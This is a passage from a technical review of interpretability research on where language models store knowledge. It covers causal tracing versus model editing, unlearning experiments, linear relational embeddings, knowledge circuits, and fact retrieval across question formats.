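The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and tracing explained only another 2.4 percentage points. When Hase and colleagues averaged all three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers. The high rewrite scores therefore can't fully explain the lack of a positive relationship.

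They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset made of questions, and with a localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero. They also examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were strong in only a few layers. This was a useful check because if a fact is spread across the whole network, any edit will change part of it. Even for these 74 facts, tracing raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

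### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

The mismatch could have arisen because tracing recovers the right answer from a noised subject, while a standard edit inserts a wrong answer for a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing task and repeated the comparison with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The last column gives the largest contribution of tracing among the four methods.

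| Task | Subject | Goal of the edit | Variance tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (standard) | Clean | Make a false answer more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Clean | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Clean | Make the right answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Clean | Make the right answer more likely | 1.1 |
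| Fact Forcing | Noised | Make the right answer more likely | 3.2 |

The result for Fact Erasure is especially surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to remove it.

Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable positive relationship between tracing and edit success, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing added 0.3 points with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Fact Amplification has the same goal but a clean subject, so the noise seems to explain the difference. This makes sense because both tracing and Fact Forcing have to make up for subject information that the noise removed. Even in Fact Forcing, the choice of layer predicted edit success far better than tracing did.

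### What tracing can still tell an editor

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing test different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing measures the information that hidden states carry while the model processes a prompt, whereas an edit changes weights. A hidden state at layer 15 includes what all the earlier layers have added, so restoring it can recover the answer without showing which weights supplied the information.

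An edit can also override a fact without changing the weights that hold it. All layers add to the same hidden states, so a strong contribution from one layer can outweigh those of several others. Hase and colleagues suggest, much as Meng and colleagues conjectured, that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. If this is true, edits should work at many layers, and success at one layer can't show where the fact was originally stored.

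Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, provides evidence of such overriding. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly did remove the knowledge, so locating knowledge correctly can be useful, even though a change in the model's answers doesn't confirm the location.

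Tracing has also helped guide editing by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) investigate whether a more detailed account of the mechanism can make editing and unlearning more precise. They compare components found by causal tracing with MLP layers that look up facts about the subject. They hypothesize that edits should target this lookup, because if the knowledge stays in the hidden states, another prompt may still extract it.

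*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial counterexample to the negative results. It reports that, in Gemma3, editing the layers chosen by causal tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures, though the difference was less than half a point on three of those four. The last layers are also a weak comparison, since ROME did worst at the last layer in GPT-J.

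### Editing through the subject or the relation

A triple can also be edited through its relation. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, reasoned that if a model stores a triple as one unit, editing it through the entity (the subject) or through the relation should have the same effect. They tried both kinds of edit in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows how often the models gave the new answer after a ROME edit.

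| Model | Edited through | Tested on entity knowledge | Tested on relation knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-J | Entity | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 31.0% | 100.0% |

Entity edits mostly carried over to the relation tests, although success fell to about 74% when the prompts were reworded. Relation edits carried over poorly to the entity tests. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. But this conclusion again depends on inferring storage from the effects of edits, and they don't explain how they built the two sets of test prompts. Differences between the prompts could account for part of the gap.

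Their tracing experiment is more informative about location. They added noise to the relation words instead of the subject words in 1,207 factual statements. The strongest effects then appeared in attention in the middle and upper layers and in higher MLP layers. The location that tracing identifies therefore depends on which part of the triple the experimenter corrupts.

### Retests on newer models

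*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the negative result has held up in later work, citing a follow-up on additional models, and proposes using gradients instead of tracing to choose layers. Many researchers still use tracing for this. For example, *Moir* (2026) uses it to justify editing layers 2 to 7 of Llama-3.1-8B.

Park and Jo compared tracing and editing in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing effects had faded. Two other localisation methods gave results close to those from tracing in Dream, so the mismatch probably isn't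 due to a tracing error. Both correlations use averages over facts, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that tracing predicts the best layer for an individual fact.

The token position where tracing effects peak can also differ from the one where edits work best. In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing effects peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last token.

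A failed edit is also weak evidence against a location. In LLaDA, edits that inserted four-token answers initially succeeded in 39% of cases. When Park and Jo also optimised the edit for partly completed answers, using the same layers and number of optimisation steps, the success rate rose to 73%. So the initial failures came from the way they computed the edit. The same problem could affect edits to rules, whose answers often have several tokens.

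### Unlearning knowledge planted in known weights

Tracing might be too inaccurate to help. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose where to store the knowledge. They taught Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors in the second MLP matrices. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%.

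Lee and colleagues found that knowing the right location made no detectable difference to unlearning. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retaining knowledge, no comparison approached statistical significance. They also trained each MLP layer directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and updating the wrong vectors worked about as well as updating the right ones.

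In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found that knowing where information is stored can help make its removal last. They planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of two OLMo models. The best ordinary unlearning method removed email addresses from the 1-billion-parameter model's answers almost as well as a method restricted to the right weights. But its changes were barely concentrated in those weights, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 means no concentration and 1 means perfect. In later tests of whether the addresses would resurface, the restricted method leaked the fewest. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to resurfacing.

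Both studies can be right, because Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the knowledge would return. But their comparison is better controlled, since they ran the same algorithm on the right and wrong vectors. Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared different algorithms, so some of the advantage may come from the algorithm rather than the location. Both studies confined the knowledge to selected weights during training, which ordinary training doesn't do.

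### Edits to other kinds of knowledge

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem outside triples. They studied the truthfulness of Alpaca-7B's answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness, and simple edits to those heads worked much better than the same edits to random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits for each set of heads, random heads often did as well. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five for which editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

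The first comparison would have seemed to confirm the location. It included random heads as a control, but the type of edit favoured the selected heads. Comparing locations is therefore informative only if the edits at each one are equally well optimised.

The same caution applies to commonsense knowledge and social bias. Suppose an edit to a middle MLP layer makes "she" and "he" equally likely after "The nurse said that". This shows that the layer can influence the pronoun, but the edit may be offsetting a preference that comes from other layers. The result would be weak evidence that the stereotype was stored in the edited layer, especially if nobody had tried comparable edits elsewhere in the model.

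Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts, and they warn that trends may differ for other forms of knowledge. Tracing might predict edit success better for commonsense or bias than for triples, but a successful edit alone can't establish that.

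## Factual, commonsense, bias and word relations tested in one format

Kinds of knowledge are hard to compare when the task changes along with the content. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) kept the task the same by writing commonsense knowledge, stereotypes and facts about words as relation triples and testing them by completion alongside encyclopedic facts.

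### The 47 relations

Each relation has a prompt template and a list of subjects with their objects. Most of the factual relations come from CounterFact, and six come from Wikidata. Hernandez and colleagues compiled the commonsense, bias and word relations themselves.

| Category | Relations | Example | Items | GPT-J correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) | 9,696 | 4,652 |
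| Commonsense | 8 | (banana, has colour, yellow) | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | 6 | (close, past tense, closed) | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | 7 | (doctor, has gender, man) | 213 | 96 |

The analysis used only items that GPT-J completed correctly. GPT-J's success rate was between 45% and 63% in every category, but 85% of the usable items were factual because that category was much larger. The relation between occupations and gender had about ten usable items.

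In the bias category, the dataset records the stereotyped answer as the object, so GPT-J's answer counts as correct when it matches the stereotype. The category also includes guessing a person's religion or birthplace from a name. The later section on social bias covers tests that don't need a recorded answer.

The linguistic category covers only antonyms, comparatives, superlatives, past tenses, and the first and last letters of words. It leaves out agreement, as in "these students", which would be hard to write as triples. Using the same format for every category therefore limited the kinds of knowledge that could be compared.

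Some items are also obscure. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reused the dataset for another purpose and kept only 15 relations, partly because the models it tested could not complete items such as one asking for the archnemesis of the superhero Martian Manhunter.

### Reading out an answer with a linear map

After GPT-J has processed "Miles Davis", many layers of attention and MLP computation remain before it predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single linear map could replace that computation for all subjects of a relation. They call this map a linear relational embedding (LRE):

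$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W_r \mathbf{s} + b_r$$

Here **s** is the hidden state at the subject's last token, taken from an early or middle layer. The output approximates **o**, the final hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The matrix $W_r$ and the constant $b_r$ are specific to the relation, so for "plays the instrument", the same pair should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar.

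Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map from the model's own computation, without training it on the answers. If *F* is the computation that turns **s** into **o**, its Jacobian *J* is a matrix that records how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. Around one subject $\mathbf{s}_0$, this gives a straight-line approximation:

$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0) + J(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0)$$

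Multiplying this out gives a matrix, *J*, and a constant, $F(\mathbf{s}_0) - J\mathbf{s}_0$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged both over eight subjects, each time using the other seven as examples in the prompt. The averaged matrix underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

They evaluated each map in two ways. One is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token. If the two agree on 76 of 100 athletes, faithfulness is 0.76. Because the comparison is with the model's prediction, faithfulness measures how well the map imitates the model.

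Causality tests the map in reverse. To make GPT-J predict "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues calculated a change to his hidden state:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W_r^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

where $\mathbf{o}'$ is the final hidden state that leads to "guitar" and $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$. They added this change and let the model continue. An edit succeeded if the new object became the top prediction. In this example, the model went on to write that Miles Davis plays the "guitar live with his band".

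### Differences within and between categories

The published GPT-J scores cover 46 relations. They exclude the gender associated with university degrees because GPT-J gave too few correct answers on it. Faithfulness was above 0.6 for 22 of the 46 relations (48%). The table summarises the scores by category.

| Category | Mean faithfulness | Lowest to highest | Above 0.6 | Mean causality | Median number of possible answers |
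|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.92 | 7 of 26 | 0.72 | 28 |
| Commonsense | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 5 of 8 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Linguistic | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.98 | 4 of 6 | 0.92 | 66.5 |
| Bias | 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 6 of 6 | 0.98 | 2 |

The linear map worked worst on average for encyclopedic facts, the content on which researchers developed most localisation methods. Its faithfulness also varied widely among factual relations, at 0.92 for a country's largest city and 0.06 for a company's CEO. No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% on CEOs, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

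Differences between the category averages account for only about 31% of the variance in faithfulness across the 46 relations, and the rest is variation between relations in the same category. Whether a relation is factual is therefore a poor predictor of whether a linear map will work for it. An experimenter who tested only capitals and largest cities would conclude that GPT-J reads out facts linearly, but would conclude the opposite from testing only CEOs and parents.

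The high bias scores warrant particular caution because four of the six scored relations have only two possible answers. A map that always chose the more common of two answers would often agree with the model. Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps beat random guessing, which is an easier baseline to beat than always giving the most common answer.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations. For country currencies, for example, the map matched the model's prediction 58% of the time, but edits based on it succeeded 98% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a map can support successful edits even when it doesn't fully capture the model's computation. As with edits to weights, a successful edit doesn't show how the model normally produces the answer.

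The relations ranked in a fairly similar order across the three models, which date from 2019 to 2023. GPT-J's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's.

### Circuits for 14 of the relations

A linear map represents everything between the subject and the answer as one step. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the parts involved by searching for circuits in GPT-2 medium, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, using the same dataset.

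They represented the model as a network in which the nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. They then removed one connection at a time by setting its contribution to zero, and measured the effect on the probability of the correct object:

$$S(e) = \log P(o \mid s, r) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o \mid s, r)$$

If removing connection *e* made less difference than a chosen threshold, they left it out permanently. The remaining connections formed the circuit for that relation.

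They built each circuit on validation items that the full model mostly got right, then tried it on separate test items. An answer counted as correct if the object was among the ten most probable tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Category | Relation | Connections | Circuit, validation | Full model, test | Circuit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Adjective antonym | 573 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
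| Linguistic | First letter of a word | 432 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Linguistic | Last letter of a word | 230 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Commonsense | Object's broader category | 102 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Commonsense | Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Commonsense | Work location | 422 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Factual | Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factual | Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
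| Factual | Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Factual | Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Bias | Religion guessed from a name | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Bias | Age associated with an occupation | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bias | Gender associated with an occupation | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Bias | Birthplace guessed from a name | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

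Yao and colleagues report that circuits with less than 10% of the model's connections retained over 70% of its performance, based on an average validation score of 0.73 across all 14 relations. Scores appear to differ widely between factual relations, which averaged 0.84, and commonsense relations, which averaged 0.53. Linguistic relations averaged 0.87 and bias relations 0.68.

That difference is fragile, because each category average covers only three or four relations. The commonsense average is low mainly because the circuit for the colour inside a fruit scored 0.20. Without that relation, the average would be 0.69, almost the same as for bias. The dataset has only 36 items for this relation, including those the model gets wrong.

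Such a failure could occur because the model doesn't use the same mechanism for every item in a relation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average over all examples and return one circuit, without testing whether a single mechanism handles the whole dataset. If the mechanism varies between fruits, that circuit would work poorly for many of them, but nobody has shown that this explains the fruit result.

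On the test set, the circuits for factual relations outperformed the full model, averaging 0.47 compared with 0.21. The circuits for commonsense relations did worse than the full model, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.56, again mostly because of the fruit relation. The circuit for capital cities answered every validation item correctly, but both it and the full model got every test item wrong.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit can outperform the full model because it excludes noise from other components. Their scoring allows another explanation, because the correct object only has to appear among the top ten tokens. For the relation between a country and its language, the dataset has only 14 possible answers. A circuit that promotes all common languages, whatever the country, could easily include the right one in its top ten without containing any information about which country speaks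 it. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every relation, but this control doesn't rule out a general preference for languages. Requiring the correct object to come first would be a stricter test.

The circuits also give reason to doubt a mechanism that earlier studies proposed from a narrower set of tasks. In that account, attention moves the subject to the end of the prompt and an MLP layer then converts it into the answer, for instance from "France" to "Paris". If so, the subject should rank highly at the end of the prompt, but Yao and colleagues rarely found that it did. When they traced "The official language of France is", the output of an important attention head already contained "French". They warn that conclusions from a couple of related tasks, such as naming capitals, may not apply to all kinds of knowledge.

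### Why some relations fit a linear map better

Later studies have tried to explain why linear maps work for some relations and fail for others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same wide spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, with faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that much of the difference comes from what the subject's hidden state contains before the prompt specifies a relation.

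To test this, they developed the entity lens. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", so France becomes "France is known for", and ranked the tokens that its hidden state would lead the model to produce. The version behind their main result is

$$\text{CEL}(e) = \text{mean}_i\,[J_i(\mathbf{s}_e - \mathbf{s}_i)]$$

where $\mathbf{s}_e$ is the subject's hidden state, and $\mathbf{s}_i$ and $J_i$ are the hidden state and Jacobian for another subject of the same type. For France, the other subjects would be countries. The lens receives no information about capitals or languages.

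Rohweder and colleagues then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer when asked about a particular relation. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for company CEOs. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear map. They conclude that a linear map tends to work when the subject readily evokes the answer, and that differences between relations partly reflect the subjects they contain.

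The result was weaker in the other six models tested, with correlations from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, simply converting the subject's hidden state into a ranking of tokens predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. Prompt wording also affected the correlation. In Qwen3 8B, putting "Entity:" before the neutral prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.73.

The lens also cannot explain the differences between the four categories. Its prompt makes little sense for verbs, adjectives, occupations or tasks, so Rohweder and colleagues restricted the study to named subjects such as people, countries and companies. This left 25 factual relations, three bias relations and no commonsense or linguistic ones.

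**The number of possible answers** was only weakly related to faithfulness overall, but it mattered at the extremes. A map can choose correctly between two genders even if gender is not the first thing a name brings to mind. For fathers, mothers and CEOs, almost every subject has a different answer, and the maps failed more badly than the lens predicted. The number of answers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in GPT-J comparatives have 57 possible answers and a faithfulness of 0.98, while the instrument a person plays has only six and a faithfulness of 0.59.

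Uninformative first tokens can make a linear map look better than it is, because both the map and the lens deal only with the first token of an answer. When OLMo had to name a person's university, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that also predicts "University" agrees with the model without identifying the institution.

Rohweder and colleagues corrected an error caused by OLMo's tokenizer, which splits a year so that the first token is just a space. Both the model and the linear maps for presidents' birth and election years predicted this space, so the maps appeared perfectly faithful. After the correction, faithfulness was 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years. If left in, the error would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

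Some failures may come from the subject's name. For Rolf Thommessen, listed in the dataset as an actor, the lens's top token was the beginning of "whistleblowing". Rohweder and colleagues think the model associated the surname with a law firm known for that topic. If the model associated the name with the wrong Thommessen, a poor result is little evidence about how it represents occupations.

Training data may be another explanation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear representations are closely linked to how often a subject and its object appear together in the training text. In OLMo, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents containing both names and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. These explanations may overlap, because frequent mentions together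 could make a subject evoke its answer.

Popovič and Färber found a related pattern when they trained classifiers to recognise which relation a sentence expresses. Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects in Wikidata, and for those whose subjects and objects tend to be linked by several relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for "part of", on a measure combining precision and recall. But the linear map for the constellation relation had a faithfulness of only 0.41 in GPT-J and 0.47 in OLMo. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a relation can be easy to recognise even when its answers are not easy to read out linearly.

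### Maps that work for more than one relation

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's linear map to the subjects of every other relation. If a map contained only the information needed for its own relation, it should fail on the others.

Some maps transferred well to other relations. In GPT-J, the maps for the gender associated with a characteristic, an occupation or a university degree could replace one another with a faithfulness of around 0.65. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map itself. Maps that produce countries also formed a group. It included the map from a city to its country, listed in the dataset as factual, and the map from a name to a guessed birthplace, listed as bias.

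Christ and colleagues conclude that a linear map extracts a broad property, such as country or gender, from whatever subject it receives. To examine this, they expanded the dataset to 79 relations, adding groups of relations they expected to share a property. Many did, but the gender relations split into two sets, one for roles such as occupations and one for people's names. The relations they had grouped under age didn't transfer to one another at all, so two maps can share a topic without being interchangeable.

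Some transfer is also superficial. The map for a word's first letter worked well for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. This may help explain the high scores for comparatives and superlatives, where much of the task is repeating the start of the subject.

Rohweder and colleagues obtained a compatible result by combining parts of two maps. They joined the constant from the capital-city map to the part of the largest-city map that processes the subject, and tested the combination on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The mixed map produced the capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital-city map, while the constant alone produced none. In this case, the constant determined which relation the map completed, and the part that processes the subject was largely interchangeable between the two maps.

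In GPT-2 medium, Yao and colleagues found the same attention head, number 12 in layer 21, in the circuits for a city's country, a country's language and a birthplace guessed from a name. They describe the head as mapping information related to countries. Factual and bias relations therefore share a component here, but these relations all involve countries. The overlap doesn't show whether the model also shares components between a fact about a city and a stereotype about nurses.

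### What the common format leaves open

Because all 47 relations are tested by completion, task format cannot explain the differences between categories. But the categories also differ in their subjects, in how many answers are possible and in how often those answers appear in training text. A fairer comparison would match relations on these properties, for instance by pairing a factual and a commonsense relation that each have about ten common, one-token answers.

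Testing in a single format cannot show whether the results depend on that format. The two main studies also used it differently. Hernandez and colleagues included examples in their prompts, while Yao and colleagues built the circuits in the table without them. When Yao and colleagues added an example in a separate experiment, the circuit included new attention heads. Evidence on rewording is mixed. Hernandez and colleagues found that it changed little across four relations, with faithfulness for capitals staying between 0.84 and 0.87. Rohweder and colleagues report that *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that linearity varies with phrasing, model and layer. That paper tested properties of whole sentences, such as tense and truthfulness.

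The main limitation of an LRE for studying storage is that it describes how an answer can be read out from a hidden state but doesn't identify the weights that put the information there. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each map by how well edits worked. The best layers ranged from the input vectors to layer 11 for factual relations, from layer 4 to 8 for commonsense, from layer 6 to 11 for linguistic and from the input vectors to layer 7 for bias. This overlap doesn't establish a shared storage area, because the layers where a map works can change with the prompt. For the sport a person plays, faithfulness fell sharply after layer 17, but not when the prompt left out the words "plays the sport of".

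A hidden state can also contain an answer that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the statement again. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time, but applying the linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

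A model can also give a fluent answer when it has no fact to recall. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models about invented subjects, using 15 factual relations. The models were more likely to make up an answer when the relation was highly linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For instance, one model said that the nonexistent Tedoso Hall is in the United States. Lu and colleagues didn't test the cause directly, and relations with a few common answers may encourage guessing. But when a relation fits a linear map well, the model may also find it easy to produce a plausible answer for any subject, even one it has stored nothing about.

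## The same fact asked in different ways

An experiment can keep the fact constant and change the question, instead of testing different kinds of knowledge by completion. If the fact's location in the model changes with the question, then a difference in location between two kinds of knowledge means little when the tests also differ in format.

Elhelo and colleagues ran a detailed version of this experiment, asking about the same facts in the six formats introduced earlier, from completion to true/false. They tested whether language models use the same record for a fact however the question is worded, as a well-designed database does. They first examined the models' answers during training, then the components behind those answers.

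### Facts that appear in one format before another

If all formats draw on one store, a model that can retrieve a fact in one format should be able to retrieve it in every other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues write this prediction as

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Here $E(f,t)$ is the training step at which fact *f* becomes available in format *t*, and $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest step at which it is available in any other format. $E(\cdot,t)$ is the step at which the model can handle format *t*, meaning it reliably retrieves at least 25% of the facts in that format. Suppose a model can complete "The capital city of France is" from step 80,000 and can handle multiple choice from step 99,000. If both formats draw on a single store of facts, the model should pick Paris from four cities by step 99,000. If it only does so from step 300,000, the case counts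 against a single store.

They followed 230 facts from five relations through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. A fact counted as available when the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten wordings, exceeded 0.6. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1, it failed for 50.3% of 1,074 combinations. Changing the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model, but raising it to 0.8 reduced the larger model's failure rate to 33.5%.

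The table shows the results for the smaller model.

| Format | Model can handle it from | Combinations tested | Fact available when expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Step 70,000 | 135 | 31.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Step 70,000 | 175 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 163 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 148 | 72.3% |
| Picking the wrong answer | Step 868,000 | 191 | 41.9% |
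| True/false | Last stage of pretraining | 219 | 65.3% |

Some of these failures probably occur because the model knew the fact weakly. Picking Paris from a list that also contains Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia takes only a weak association with France, while producing "Paris" takes a stronger one. A model with a single store of facts could therefore pass the multiple-choice test and fail the open question when the association is weak. The results fit this explanation. When a fact first appeared in a format that offers the answer, it was available on time in only 3% to 42% of cases, not counting true/false as the later format. When it first appeared in a format that requires the model to produce the answer, the range was 40% to 90%. Even then, 10% to 60% of facts were late, so weak knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

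Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the effects of fact and format simply add up. They modelled the log-probability of the correct answer as a sum:

$$\log P = \text{average} + \text{fact} + \text{format} + \text{interaction} + \text{wording}$$

The fact and format terms measure how easy each fact and each format is overall. The interaction term captures facts that are unusually easy or hard in a particular format, and it should be zero if the effects of fact and format are independent. It explained 4% of the variance early in training and 23% in the final model, where the fact alone explained 35% and the format alone 3%. Differences between wordings within a format explained the remaining 39%.

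A single store could also produce an interaction, because probabilities have an upper limit. If nearly every fact has a probability close to 1 in an easy format, strong and weak facts look alike there but differ in a harder one. The 23% shows that results in one format poorly predict results in another, but it doesn't measure how much of the storage is separate.

The wording of a question also affects newer models. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) compared direct questions with short scenes, such as one in which a traveller arrives in Germany and heads for the capital. They tested 1,742 facts on nine models in five languages. The models generally recalled fewer facts when given scenes, especially facts about capitals and native languages, but recall of continents changed little. Recall fell less in larger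 Llama and Gemma models than in smaller ones.

### Facts a model has learned but can't retrieve

A model can learn a fact and still be unable to retrieve it when asked in a particular format. The clearest evidence comes from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, in which a model trained on plain statements almost never answered requests in list form, while a model with earlier practice in several forms usually did.

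In the main experiment, the researchers taught Pythia-410M the capitals of invented countries. The model trained only on statements did no better on list requests such as "- Capital of X:" after four times as much of that training. But when the researchers replaced the colon with "is", it gave the right capital 94.8% of the time.

They traced this difference to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. When they replaced this state in a list request with the state from a matching statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement reduced accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a prompt about a currency (94.6%). The replacement therefore enabled the model to retrieve a capital it had already learned, rather than supplying the capital itself.

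The model can learn to answer a type of request by practicing on other facts, even false ones. After practicing on capitals assigned to the wrong countries, it correctly answered 63.9% of list requests about new capitals.

Partial practice could produce the kind of failure that Elhelo and colleagues treated as evidence against a single store. In one condition, the model saw 5% of the new facts in several request forms and the rest only as statements. It then answered 38.1% of list requests about the facts it had seen only as statements. By the 25% rule, this model can handle lists, yet about 62% of those facts would count as failures. Separate stores aren't needed to explain such a result, though the comparison is rough because the two studies score answers differently.

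However, retrieval and storage aren't fully independent. The researchers also shifted the hidden state before the answer while the model was learning new capitals, without changing the training sentences, and removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, so the form of request the model processes while learning a fact can affect how it can retrieve that fact later.

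The models were small, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the detailed tests used invented facts. Pretraining also makes a difference, since Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of list requests without special practice. Every request in the study required the model to produce the answer, so the results may not extend to multiple-choice or true/false questions.

### Searching for components specific to a fact and a format

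Elhelo and colleagues looked for separate storage more directly by searching four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for the components behind each combination of fact and format. They dropped the completion format, which doesn't suit models trained for chat, and added questions that combine two facts. They used only facts well known enough for the model to get them right in every format.

For each combination, they trained a mask, a list of on/off switches for all the attention heads and MLP neurons in the model. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had already used learned masks to look for reusable parts of neural networks, as they describe in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). Elhelo and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

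$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The last term keeps the selection small. The others correspond to three criteria, shown here for France's capital as an open question.

| Criterion | Intervention | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the selected components to zero | The model no longer answers "Paris" |
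| Sufficiency | Replace "France" with a placeholder such as "xx", then restore the selected components' values from the normal run | The model answers "Paris" again |
| Specificity | Apply both interventions to other cases | Little changes for the same fact in other formats, or for other facts in open questions |

The main example tested OLMo-2-7B on the official languages of 22 countries. Ablating the selected components reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

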